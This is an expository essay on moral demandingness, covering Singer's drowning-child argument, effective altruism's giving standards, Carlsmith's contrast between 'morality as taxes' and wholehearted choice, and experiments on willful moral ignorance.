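# Morality as taxes and wholehearted choice: Joe Carlsmith on the demands of altruism

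## Singer's drowning child and the objection that morality asks too much

The demands of altruism are what a person ought to give up in order to help others. Philosophers disagree about how much that is when the people in need are strangers, and for fifty years much of the debate has centred on one short article, Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, starts with a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom almost everyone agrees a passerby should save. He concludes that people in rich countries act wrongly when they spend money on things they do not need. Many readers find this conclusion very hard to believe, even though the starting point seems obvious to them.

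### From the pond to Bengal

Singer wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had been among the more generous countries, yet it expected to spend up to £440 million developing the Concorde airliner.

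Singer's argument has three premises. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. Singer does not argue for this and tells anyone who disagrees to stop reading. The second, on which the argument mainly depends, is that whenever people can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", they ought to do it. Singer means that helping must not cause something comparably bad, involve an act that is wrong in itself, or require giving up a moral good as weighty as the harm it prevents. The third is the factual claim that gifts to relief organisations prevent such suffering and death. It follows that people who can give without a comparable sacrifice ought to give.

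That is the strong form of the principle. Singer also offers a moderate form, which requires people to prevent only very bad things, and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything "morally significant". He illustrates the moderate form with the pond, where wading in will muddy the rescuer's clothes, a trivial loss beside the death of a child. The two forms differ over losses that matter, but matter less than a life. Suppose a woman could save a stranger only by selling the piano she has played since childhood. Losing it is arguably morally significant, so under the moderate principle she may keep it. But the loss is not comparable to a death, so under the strong principle she must sell it. Singer thinks the strong form is correct. He includes the moderate one to show that even following a principle he regards as undeniable would slow the consumer society and perhaps end it.

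Neither form of Singer's principle makes an exception for distance or for the presence of other people who could help. Singer allows that distance may once have mattered because people could judge and meet their neighbours' needs better than those of foreigners, but he says relief workers on the spot have largely removed that reason. Nobody thinks a bystander may leave the child in the pond because several others are standing there doing nothing. A subtler argument is that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough for the refugees, so no one owes more than £5. Singer answers that this shows only what each person would owe *if* everyone gave £5, and not everyone does.

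The philosopher Theron Pummer defends the same step with a newer case. A hiker's phone shows that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger, and a payment will send a bulldozer to block it. Pummer contends that if the hiker must pay when the stranger is ten feet away, the hiker must also pay when the stranger is a thousand miles away. Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, agrees that distance alone does not make the difference, but doubts that failing to donate is like leaving the child in the pond. On Sinclair's account, leaving the child is wrong because the passer-by has taken in the child's plight and does nothing, which denies the child a basic kind of recognition. A cyclist who rides past without noticing that a five-year-old is about to fall into a river has not committed that wrong, however near the child was. Sinclair thinks potential donors are usually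 in the cyclist's position.

This fits how people ordinarily react. It is less helpful to someone who has read Singer's article and looked up what a donation can do, since that person has noticed much more than the cyclist did. Sinclair also recognises the obvious reply that failing to notice can itself be wrong.

### Why the argument repeats, and what the clothes would cost

The rescuer can go home once the one child is out of the pond, but the premises that support a donor's first gift also support the next one. The strong principle requires the next gift unless the giver would lose something comparable in moral importance to the harm it would prevent. Past giving can affect this comparison only by leaving the giver poorer, which makes the loss more important, or by reducing the need, which makes the harm prevented less important.

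Singer accepts that his strong principle is this demanding. It requires people to give until they reach what he calls the level of marginal utility, where another gift would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. He says this means living in very nearly the material conditions of a Bengali refugee. He applies the same reasoning to time, arguing that people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, though he allows that exhausted people achieve less.

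Donations have not exhausted the need so far. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, raised a record $616 million in its 2025 reporting year. Yet more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes, according to GiveWell (2026). On 30 November 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures committed a further $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. As Reid (2026) acknowledges in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, extra money lowers the good that each additional dollar does, but even this sum does not close the funding gap. So *b* falls as donors give more, but one person giving a few thousand dollars a year hardly changes it.

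The price of the rescue has changed more than the need has. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists average costs per life saved for the money that GiveWell directed to four programmes in 2022–2024:

| Programme | Estimated cost per life saved |
| --- | --- |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria | $4,500 |
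| Nets to prevent malaria | $5,500 |

To match these figures, the rescuer at the pond would have to ruin an outfit worth between $3,500 and $5,500. Most people would probably still say the rescuer should wade in, and that judgment is enough to support the strong principle. The moderate principle is harder to defend. Muddy clothes are a trivial loss, but $4,000 is several weeks' pay for many people in rich countries, and someone could fairly call losing it morally significant.

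The same problem arises with smaller gifts. The malaria medicine costs about $7 per child, so the price of a $70 jacket would protect ten children. Most of them would have survived without it, which is why saving a life costs hundreds of times as much as protecting one child. Still, protecting ten children is worth far more than a jacket, so the moderate principle seems to require giving the $70, and to require it again for the next jacket. Giving up one jacket is not a significant loss, but giving up all such purchases for a lifetime may well be. Singer's wording does not settle whether to weigh the losses one at a time or together.

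### Duty, charity and the demandingness objection

Ordinary moral thinking leaves a large gap between what people must do and what it would be admirable to do. An act is obligatory if it is wrong to omit it, and permissible if it is not wrong to do it. A supererogatory act is good to do but not wrong to omit, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. Most people consider giving to famine relief supererogatory, since they praise those who give and do not blame those who don't. Singer argues that it is obligatory. On his view, buying new clothes to look well dressed, which nearly everyone thinks permissible, is wrong. He does not deny that some acts are supererogatory, but he leaves open where to draw the line.

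The usual protest is the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral claim is probably false if it would require great sacrifices. *Demandingness of morality* (2022), a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, reports that some authors think there is a limit to how much morality can require, and that exceeding it is reason enough to reject a theory. *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of Joe, who could give up a kidney. According to the objection, this is so much to require of Joe that he would do nothing wrong by keeping the kidney. Showing that he is unlikely to agree would not be enough to establish this, because people often fail to do what they ought to do.

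The objection to Singer is that if the strong principle is true, affluent people must give until they are nearly as poor as refugees, but they have no such duty, so the principle is false. Singer agrees that the principle implies this duty but rejects the claim that people don't have it. He cannot see why the conclusion should count against his position rather than against our ordinary standards. Logic alone will not settle this, because each side uses the conviction it holds more firmly to reject the other. Sinclair points out that the pond case is far more convincing than the principle that is supposed to explain it, so an objector can reject the strong principle and still believe that the child must be saved.

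Singer also discusses a more practical worry, raised by the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson. If the moral code demands too much of ordinary people, they may stop obeying all of it, including its ban on murder. Singer replies that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. In a society where giving away five per cent of one's income seems very generous, a proposal to give half sounds absurd, but in another society it might sound stingy. He adds that the worry is about what to require of other people, so it doesn't settle what we ourselves ought to do.

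It is also hard to measure how demanding a moral theory is. Singer's principle demands so much because the world contains so much preventable misery, and it would demand nothing in a world without any. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues that to assess a moral theory fairly, we should usually consider how much it would demand in other possible worlds. That makes it very difficult to compare theories overall, and York thinks this should shake our confidence even in common-sense morality. If York is right, the amount Singer's theory demands of affluent people today is not enough to show that it is more demanding than common-sense morality.

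### Effective altruism and the conditional duty

Effective altruism is a project and movement to find the best ways to help others and act on them. Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, says in *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* that Singer's article helped to inspire the modern practice of effective giving. The movement appeals to donors with an argument like Singer's, so it raises the same question of where the giving should stop.

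Effective altruism's usual answer to how much people should give is ten per cent. Berg (2023), in *Why Ten Percent?*, finds it odd that effective altruists are strict about where the money should go but say comparatively little about how much people should give. William MacAskill, a founder of Giving What We Can, has said that the number is in a sense "totally arbitrary". He prefers to define effective altruism as an optional project. But effective altruists, including Singer, also criticise donors who never took up the project, such as David Geffen, who gave millions to a performing arts centre in New York. It would be strange to criticise them for this if the project were optional.

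Pummer has proposed a way to keep the criticism without the heavy demands. Imagine two runaway trolleys, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop only one of them, and you will lose your arm doing it. Pummer holds that you may refuse, but that if you are willing to lose the arm, you must save the hundred, and it would be wrong to save the one. On his view, giving works the same way. People may decline to make a costly donation, but those who do give must give effectively. If this conditional duty were all that effective altruists needed, they would not have to take a position on how demanding morality is.

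Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, argues that the conditional duty applies to only a narrow range of real donations, so effective altruists must accept that well-off people have at least fairly demanding unconditional duties. Donors often have attachments to particular causes, unlike the person at the trolleys, who loses the same arm either way and has no special attachment to either track. Someone who gives to a guide-dog charity may care about guide dogs, and would lose something by sending the money to prevent blindness abroad. Pummer allows people to favour a less effective charity when they care more about its work, but as Berg notes, that would excuse many of the donors whom effective altruists want to criticise.

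Pummer can tighten the rule so that, other things equal, it is wrong to choose a much worse act when the better one requires only slightly more sacrifice. The guide-dog donor would then be acting wrongly, but so would the person who gives nothing, because keeping $70 is much worse than protecting ten children from malaria, and giving it up is a very small sacrifice for a well-off person. The duty to give is then unconditional again, and it threatens to apply again after each donation, as Singer's does. Pummer's more recent work accepts an unconditional duty of some size. Sinclair quotes Pummer as holding that a significant proportion of people must spend at least ten per cent of their time and money on helping others.

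Berkey's argument seems right about the kind of criticism that effective altruists actually make. It means they cannot set the demandingness objection aside as a problem only for other people's theories. It does not commit them to Singer's strong principle, though, because a duty can be fairly demanding without requiring anyone to come close to a refugee's standard of living.

In December 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), published a short essay called *Wholehearted choices and "morality as taxes"* on his blog, Hands and Cities. He cross-posted it to the EA Forum on 21 December. Carlsmith had first encountered arguments like Singer's in high school, and the essay is about the frame of mind in which people receive them. It opens with the drowning child, then replaces the ruined clothes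 with a walk in the forest.

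## Two attitudes to giving something up, and the walk by the river

In *Wholehearted choices and "morality as taxes"*, Carlsmith suggests that Singer's argument leaves some of the people it impresses with a "reluctant, defensive, and quasi-adversarial" relationship to the choices it repeatedly raises. He gives the literature on demandingness as an example, because so much of it concerns the costs people "have" to pay and those they are "allowed" not to.

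### Taxes and wholehearted choices

Carlsmith calls this attitude morality as taxes. Someone who has it thinks of each person as having a personal domain, where they choose according to what they want and care about. They experience morality as an outside claim that intrudes on this domain and takes some of what they care about. They hope it won't take too much, and wonder how little they can give up without breaking the rules. They may still pay the tax in full, and may even think it's fair, but it feels like a tax because what they give up goes to a purpose that isn't theirs.

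A wholehearted choice is one a person makes without inner division, because they see both sides clearly and care more about what they gain than about what they give up. Carlsmith gives no formal definition, but he describes such a choice as "continuous with other choices" he makes about what matters most to him. Suppose a father at a concert hears that his daughter is in hospital. He leaves because he would rather be with her, without asking whether a parent is allowed to stay. Carlsmith thinks helping a stranger can be a choice of the same kind.

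"What they gain" can be something that benefits only someone else, so a wholehearted choice need not be self-interested. The father's wish for his daughter to recover is about her, even though it is his wish. He doesn't have to enjoy leaving, either. In Clearer Thinking's *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt* (2021), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Carlsmith says that acting wholeheartedly "can be profoundly sad". The father loses the music, and he can be sorry about that all the way to the hospital while having no doubt about going.

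The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Carlsmith's essay does not mention, also holds that people can be wholehearted while part of them still wants something else. Swindell (2010) explains in *Ambivalence* that Frankfurt contrasts wholeheartedness with ambivalence, in which a person has not settled which of their conflicting desires to side with. Wholehearted people have settled this, though they may still feel the conflict. Wholeheartedness does not require enthusiasm, only "an absence of restlessness or resistance".

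Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, also separates the desires a person identifies with from those they treat as intruders. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill his beloved son. He would give this desire no place among his priorities, not even as a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh, and if it overpowered him its rule would be "merely that of a tyrant". Morality as taxes also involves a force from outside, but the taxpayer usually believes its demands are legitimate. That is closer to another experience Frankfurt describes, in which people recoil from a command as too burdensome but still accept its authority.

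Frankfurt's idea of a unified will concerns how a person's desires fit together, whatever they are for. So someone could be wholehearted, in his sense, about preferring a pleasant walk to a stranger's life. Carlsmith's version also requires the person to see both sides clearly, which his thought experiment lets them do.

### The walk by the river

Carlsmith imagines setting off for the forest on a crisp autumn afternoon, for a walk he has looked forward to all week. As he gets near, he notices a commotion far off by the river, away from his route. He can't see what is going on. He considers going to look, but the light is fading, so he carries on.

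Later he learns that during his walk, a man in his early forties drowned in the river, pinned down by some machinery. The man's wife, his son and three other people were with him but could not lift it, though they might have with one more person's help.

Carlsmith then tries to picture the wife weeping and pulling at her husband, the panic in the man's eyes, and the family's pain afterwards. He also pictures the world in which somebody else arrives in time. This makes him wish he had gone to the river. He would gladly trade one beautiful walk for decades of the man's life and the family's time together.

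He admits that this case and Singer's pond "aren't very different". In both, someone could save a life by giving up something much less important. But he has changed several details, and each affects how the case feels.

The most important change from Singer's pond case is that the walker sees only a commotion, not a drowning child, so it is hard to blame him for walking on. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Carlsmith says that the pond case amounts to calling anyone who would keep their clothes clean a monster. People start defending themselves, which can hide the simpler fact that they care whether the child lives. The distance to the river mainly makes the walker's ignorance believable, and under Singer's principle distance alone would not excuse him.

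The walker also looks back on the choice, whereas the rescuer at the pond still has to make it. A person facing a choice naturally asks what they have to do. Once the man has drowned, the walker has no demand left to obey or bargain over and can only wish things had gone differently.

Carlsmith also replaces the clothes with a long autumn walk. He feels the value of such a walk more directly than the value of money, and he associates an expensive suit with frivolity. Because the walk is a real good in his life, he stays aware that giving it up would be a loss, though clearly a worthwhile one.

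As a result, regret largely replaces guilt for Carlsmith. His regret is about the man, who died and could have lived, while guilt would be about himself and whether he did wrong. He still asks whether he did wrong, but finds the question "less salient", and he adds that he can't know how he would feel if something like this really happened. One reader replied that regret seemed alien when the walker had done the best he could with what he knew, and that guilt was easier to understand.

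Carlsmith makes another change that he doesn't list among his reasons for liking the case. The drowned man has a wife and a son, and Carlsmith makes a point of imagining them, while Singer's child has no family in the story. Some of the feeling must come from this. A reader could probably get a similar effect at the pond by imagining the child's mother running towards the water. So the case doesn't show that removing the accusation is enough to change how people respond, because it also gives them a family to respond to.

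### What the walker didn't know

Several readers objected that the walker's ignorance spoils the comparison. One thought this ignorance entirely explained why the two cases feel different. The walker had no idea what the commotion was or whether he could help, and he might have made things worse by going over.

Another reader added a bystander with binoculars, who tells the walker that a man is stuck and suggests they go and help. Now that the walker knows, the case is much like Singer's pond again. This reader thought that most people who discuss these cases are in the walker's position. In the reader's view, Singer and the effective altruists are like the bystander, and nobody who has listened to them can claim to have had no idea how to help.

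This objection is right about guilt. The walker feels little guilt because he didn't know, and a well-informed donor doesn't have that excuse. If Carlsmith were arguing that people have no duty to give, the binoculars example would refute him.

A third reader replied that the story is meant to help people notice that they would want to have saved the man, whether or not morality also requires it, and isn't an argument about what anyone ought to do. On this reading, the walker's ignorance is useful because it removes the accusation, and Carlsmith finds that plenty of concern for the man is left. When the bystander turns up with binoculars, the duty comes back, but the concern was already there and remains.

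I think that reply succeeds, but it proves less than it might seem to.

The walker has already had his afternoon when he makes his wish, so he loses nothing by wishing to give it back. Someone can sincerely wish they had gone to the river last week and still not want to leave the path today. Readers also asked what would happen to the wish if somebody were drowning on every walk, which is a question about how much to give.

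### Why a taxpayer would rather not know

The bystander's offer also raises the question of whether the walker wants to look through the binoculars. Carlsmith argues that someone who sees morality as taxes has a motive not to. The argument has four steps:

1. What the taxpayer cares about is the walk, and morality sometimes makes them give it up.
2. Morality demands this only if they believe, or at least suspect, that someone needs help.
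3. So if they can't see what is happening, they keep the walk and have done nothing wrong.
4. They therefore have a reason to be glad that they couldn't see, and a reason not to look too closely next time.

Carlsmith calls this a pull towards self-deception. He notes that the self-deception is also morally wrong, but someone who sees morality as taxes treats that as one more rule, and may prefer not to notice breaking it. One reader of *Wholehearted choices and "morality as taxes"* wrote that the title immediately made them think of something people would be glad to evade.

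A wholehearted walker lacks this motive, because not knowing about the man doesn't keep him alive. Both walkers would be glad to learn that nobody had been in the river, but if somebody had been, only the taxpayer would have a reason to be glad not to have known in time.

People do avoid this kind of knowledge, at least in the laboratory. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two ways of paying themselves and another person. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the other person $1, and option B paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all the payments, 74% picked B. In a second version, they saw only their own payments, and there was an even chance that the other person's were swapped, so that A paid that person $5 and B paid $1. Choosers could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but about half didn't. When A was the unfair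 option, everyone who hadn't clicked picked it, and only 37% of all choosers picked B.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether some people had stayed ignorant just because they couldn't be bothered to click. They repeated the experiment on paper with 54 students. Choosers had to open one of two folders, so finding out took no more effort than staying ignorant, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Just over half still chose not to know. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, though with so few students these percentages are rough.

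Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. They found that 40% of participants avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when everyone was told. Two of the researchers, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, write in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that the rate was 55% when everyone was told and 39% when people could avoid the information.

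Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people choose fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. That sounds a lot like morality as taxes, where people do what morality demands but hope to avoid the demand. But Vu and Leib also found that people who chose to learn the payments were seven points more likely to be generous than people who saw them automatically. Some participants apparently wanted to know so that they could help. Vu and Leib suggest that less moral pressure, and encouragement instead of guilt, might reduce avoidance. Carlsmith would presumably agree, but their pooled results do not test the suggestion.

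The choices of people who stay ignorant also don't necessarily show selfishness. If they don't know which option pays the other person more, A and B each give that person $3 on average, and A gives the chooser a dollar more, so even a generous person who wasn't paying attention would have no reason to pick B.

In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) gave 878 people several kinds of choice to separate the possible motives. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23% stayed ignorant of what the charity would get. When they divided it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20% still did. Even when one option was plainly better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13% didn't look. Of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only about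 21% behaved as if they were looking for an excuse, choosing generously when they could see everything and selfishly when they could avoid knowing. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, a study of 6,421 participants, Exley and Kessler (2023) similarly found that a wish to look good explains some of the avoidance, but much less than one might have expected.

One group in the 2026 experiment complicates Carlsmith's argument. Of the participants who stayed ignorant at least once, 16% did so only when choosing between the two charities, where one option was fairer and the other gave more in total. These people were more generous by disposition than those who looked away only when their own money was at stake. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest that they may have found both options defensible and preferred to leave the choice to chance. If so, caring about others doesn't always make people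 want to know more. A wholehearted walker might also turn away from the river because the sight is unbearable. The avoidance argument identifies one motive for looking away that taxpayers have and wholehearted people lack, but both can share other motives.

The experiments also don't show which participants treat morality as a tax. Someone who feels no moral claim and doesn't care what a stranger gets would leave the button alone too. To test Carlsmith's idea, researchers would have to lead some participants to see generosity as a demand and others to see it as something they care about, then compare how many in each group chose to look.

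### Mistakes by one's own lights

Carlsmith says he is not evaluating the tax conception directly, and he does not deny that morality may be external to what people care about, or a constraint on it. He also does not think wholeheartedness settles every question about demandingness. He says none of this is particularly new, and mentions Nate Soares's writing on harmful uses of "should". But the difference between the two attitudes is important in his own life, and he tries to keep to the wholehearted one where he can.

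In the August 2021 interview, Carlsmith proposes that people ask themselves, "if I really understood the situation, what would I care about most?" Greenberg suggests that people have some control over the standard they judge themselves by. They can compare themselves with a morally perfect being and feel like monsters, or with the average person and feel fine, or with themselves a year ago. Carlsmith agrees that the standard makes a big difference to how they feel, but he hesitates to say there is no right answer. People can choose something they care about less over something they care about more because they haven't taken in what is at stake. They do this with their own future interests too, and nobody needs an outside rule to see that it is a mistake.

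Carlsmith also worries about people who accept Singer's conclusion, don't change how they live, and are left with a "subtle form of despair". He wonders whether his generation carries a low level of trauma from such thought experiments, though he says "trauma" may be too extreme a word. He thinks people who decide they hold back because they are monsters may be overlooking good reasons for holding back, such as a healthy distrust of any argument for giving up everything at once.

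His question makes the wholehearted attitude stricter than doing what one feels like. A walker who strolls on happily, with only a hazy idea of the commotion, may feel no inner division, but he hasn't seen both sides clearly. People can't easily check what they would care about if they really understood, and it is tempting to assume the answer they already favour.

Someone might also see everything that happened at the river and still prefer the walk. Carlsmith's question gives no grounds for criticizing that person, who is making no mistake by their own standards. If they are acting wrongly, it must be because morality binds them whatever they want. Carlsmith allows for this, telling Clearer Thinking that he does not reject obligation and that there are important questions about what might constrain us "regardless of what we care about".

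## Whether wholehearted choice settles how much to give

One reader of *Wholehearted choices and "morality as taxes"* would gladly give up a walk to save the man in the river, but doubted they would still feel that way after repeated rescues. Singer's argument covers everyone who needs help, which is like finding someone trapped under machinery on every walk, and another person beside them once the first is free. The reader imagined a rescuer who longs for one day outdoors without an emergency and eventually either gives up or puts in earplugs. Another reader expected to grow impatient with the victims and to stop wanting to see their families' panic.

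The first reader responds by rejecting the comparison to a drowning. A drowning calls for immediate, heroic effort, which nobody can keep up for a lifetime. People who try end up either consumed by guilt or indifferent, so the reader thinks that intuitions about emergencies don't carry over to everyday life. This is a good reason not to live as if every hour were an emergency, but a weaker reason to keep one's money, because a monthly bank transfer doesn't require heroic effort.

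A third reader changed the story so that the rescue costs money. You are driving when another car swerves towards a pedestrian trapped against a fence. You can ram the car to stop it without hurting anyone, but you will wreck your own car. A new one costs $5,000, which is close to GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life. The reader would ram the car the first time, and probably the second, but would by then wonder why there was no sidewalk and why the other drivers steered so badly. The third time, the reader expected to drive on and look for a more systematic solution.

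The third pedestrian's life is worth as much as the first one's, so something else must have changed. The driver is $10,000 poorer, which makes another $5,000 harder to spare. The driver has also learned that these accidents keep happening, and that a sidewalk might save more people for the same money. That is a reason to spend the third $5,000 on a sidewalk instead, but it doesn't explain why a driver would reach a limit on giving and keep the money.

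*Consequentialism and Its Demands: The Role of Institutions* (2024) develops a similar idea into a theory. In this theory, institutions take over the burden of doing good, and individuals only have to set up and maintain them, except on special occasions. Sharing the work could make each person's part much lighter. But until somebody builds the sidewalk, the driver still has to decide how much time and money to put into getting it built.

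### Storms, wrong turns and mountains

Carlsmith took up demandingness in a second essay, published in March 2021. He begins by showing how odd the demandingness objection sounds outside ethics. Suppose someone who has planned a canoe trip with friends for months reasons that a big storm would force them to cancel, so one probably isn't coming. Or suppose a driver reasons that a wrong turn three hours ago would mean driving all the way back, so there probably wasn't one. Both are reasoning badly, because something can be true even if it is inconvenient.

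He then makes the same point about what is worth having. Suppose someone's true love is waiting on top of a mountain, and the climb would be exhausting. The person at the top is just as kind and beautiful as they would be down the street, so it would be strange to conclude that true love isn't so great after all. If a thing's value doesn't depend on how hard it is to get, the difficulty is no reason to think it less valuable. Pretending otherwise doesn't help either, just as the driver who won't turn round only gets further from where they want to be.

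Finally, Carlsmith applies this to helping strangers. If people help because they care about strangers' lives, circumstances may be such that they have to give up a great deal to protect those lives. The more their help comes from care, Carlsmith argues, the less sense it makes to expect a limit on how much they could have to give up.

This conclusion is modest. Something can be just as valuable at a high price and still not be worth buying. Whether to climb the mountain depends on how much the lover wants to reach the top and how bad the climb is, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't establish either.

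One reader objected that the analogy works only for a moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts just as there are facts about storms. Someone who thinks the purpose of ethics is to guide action can say that a rule almost nobody follows has failed, but a storm can't fail in that way. This is a good objection to the argument about duty. It is weaker against the argument about care, which depends only on what a particular person would want if they understood the situation.

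The same reader noticed a missing step in Carlsmith's example of a patient who will lose their legs without an expensive treatment. To get from "losing my legs would be very bad" to "I should pay", the patient also has to believe that one should pay to prevent very bad things. If the treatment is ruinously expensive, the patient could come to doubt that belief and still think it would be terrible to lose their legs. Singer's critics can similarly agree that a child's death is terrible whatever it costs to prevent, but deny that people must always prevent it when doing so wouldn't require a comparable sacrifice. Carlsmith's examples don't refute them. The missing step is easier to supply for someone acting from care, since caring more about one thing than another is already a reason to choose it.

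People also care about many things at once, and about what kind of people they are. A mother might care a great deal about strangers and also want to be someone who is home for dinner with her children. An unlimited demand to help would fit the first concern but conflict with the second. Carlsmith can accept this, and he mentions how complex people's concerns are. But it means her giving will probably have a limit, set by the other things she loves.

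### How high a tax can go

Carlsmith concedes that there may be a limit to what morality demands if it isn't rooted in care. But ordinary morality sometimes requires people to give up everything. A man racing to hospital to save his own life may not run over a pedestrian, even if he will die as a result. Carlsmith thinks people mainly resist a totalizing demand, one that leaves room for their other concerns only as means to meeting it. Under such a demand, a father could read to his children only if the break made him more useful to strangers.

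If moral obligations are rules a community adopts for everyone's benefit and enforces with blame, they really are like taxes. Carlsmith grants that the rate then can't be too high, because too few people would pay it or vote for a government that imposed it. But he adds that people who didn't know whether they would be rich or poor might vote for a very high rate. A fixed limit would also stay the same however much was at stake. If $3,000 saved ten thousand lives, many people would accept heavier demands, and it would be hard to explain why saving one life could never justify them.

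The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards*, treats how much to give as a practical question. He compares a moral standard to a price, in effort, that society charges people for the right to think of themselves as good. If the standard is too low, people do less than they would willingly have done, and if it is too high, they give up. When Alexander believed he owed an unlimited amount, he kept giving the same small sum, since no gift would have been enough. Then he met a group who agreed that anyone giving 10% should feel proud, and he immediately pledged 10%.

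If half of a population would accept a 10% standard and only one person in twenty would accept a 50% standard, the lower standard would raise twice as much. Alexander admits he doesn't know how to find the best standard, and his main evidence about donations is his own case. A friend of his pointed out that extraordinary efforts from a few billionaires or scientists might matter more than modest efforts from everyone.

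Alexander's limit applies to blame, not to how much good a person could do. In *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), he describes morality as an attempt to "triage the infinite demands" of axiology, the study of what is good. On his view, the world would be better if you donated everything, but the moral rule is 10%, and people with energy left over can do more. Someone who cares about strangers and has already given 10% still has to decide whether to give more.

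Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, may call heavy giving obligatory, but they usually don't want to blame people who fall short as they would blame someone who left a child to drown in a pond. He suggests marking this weaker kind of obligation with an asterisk. In *#152 – Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (2023), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he also doubted that people who don't donate deserve the harsh judgment that the pond case invites.

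The philosopher Liam Murphy instead bases a limit on fairness. According to *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, he thinks it is unfair for morality to make you take on burdens that are left over only because other people haven't done their part. On his view, you owe roughly what you would owe if everyone gave. Singer's answer to the £5 argument was that not everyone does give, but Murphy would reply that you don't have to make up the shortfall. This is hard to accept in the pond case, because if two children were drowning and the only other bystander walked off, few people would think you could leave after saving one.

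Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, would let people count their own interests for more than other people's, by some multiplier *M*. A sacrifice that harms you by *C* and benefits others by *B* is then obligatory only when *B* is greater than *M* × *C*. If *M* is 10, Joe could keep his kidney unless donating it would do someone more than ten times as much good as it did him harm.

Shelly Kagan objected that the same multiplier would let people harm each other. You could injure a stranger for your own benefit, so long as the injury was less than ten times as bad as the benefit was good, and hardly anyone accepts that. The multiplier also protects donors less than it appears to, because someone's death is far more than ten times as bad as a well-off person's loss of $5,000.

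### Joe, Sally and the village guard

Sobel asks how the demandingness objection looks to Sally, who will die without Joe's kidney. She could complain that a morality permitting him to keep it is too demanding of her, and she would lose more than he would.

To dismiss Sally's complaint, you must already think that the sacrifices morality requires people to make matter more than the harm it allows people to suffer when nobody helps them. That may be true, but anyone who believes it has already rejected consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results overall. Sobel concludes that the objection can't be the basic reason for rejecting consequentialism. Adding up Joe's sacrifices over a lifetime doesn't help, because it still leaves out what happens to people like Sally.

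Morality as taxes depends on the same assumption. People who see morality this way think of the walk as theirs and of morality as taking it away, but they don't think of themselves as taking anything from the man in the river. A wholehearted person considers both losses from the start. That person might still keep the walk, or the kidney, but would have to consider Sally's side in deciding to.

York offers a separate reason to doubt that there is a fixed limit on what morality can require. In York's example, villagers agree to take turns keeping watch at night. If attackers come, the guard must blow a horn to wake the others, even though the noise will draw the attackers to her. When attacks are rare, most guards give up very little. If attackers come every few nights, keeping watch becomes extremely dangerous, but the guard still has to blow the horn, because the others are depending on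 her and she has slept safely while they took the same risk.

Common-sense morality can therefore be very demanding too, as it is for parents trying to keep their children alive in a famine or a war. York concludes that no sacrifice is too great in itself, though it can be too great for the reasons behind it. For example, a man shouldn't have to die so that everyone in the world can have a free latte, even if the lattes added up to more happiness than he lost.

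The guard made an agreement and benefits from it, and parents have a special responsibility for their children. Most donors have no such tie to a stranger with malaria, so York's examples don't show that donors owe strangers as much. But an objector can't just point to the size of the sacrifice, and has to explain why the stranger's need is too weak a reason for it.

### Whether people find the demands unreasonable

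Philosophers who use the demandingness objection usually assume that most people share it. Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, tested this on 143 students and staff at a German university. In one scenario, a newly qualified engineer can go to Africa to build an orphanage that nobody else will build, or take a job at home. In the hardest version, the job at home is very well paid and is the engineer's dream job. Participants said what they would do, what was "the thing to do" overall, and what morality demanded.

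As the sacrifice grew, more people thought the engineer, or the person in one of three other scenarios, had better reason to put themselves first. Even in the hardest versions, fewer than half thought so on average, though the share peaked at 63% in a scenario about giving up a large inheritance. Fewer than 28% thought both that there was more reason to refuse the sacrifice and that it wasn't morally required.

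In *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, Tanyi and Bruder (2014) ran a similar study with 1,001 people who broadly matched the German adult population in age, gender and education. In the hardest versions, under 55% thought there was more reason to refuse the sacrifice than to make it, and under 29% also thought that morality didn't demand it.

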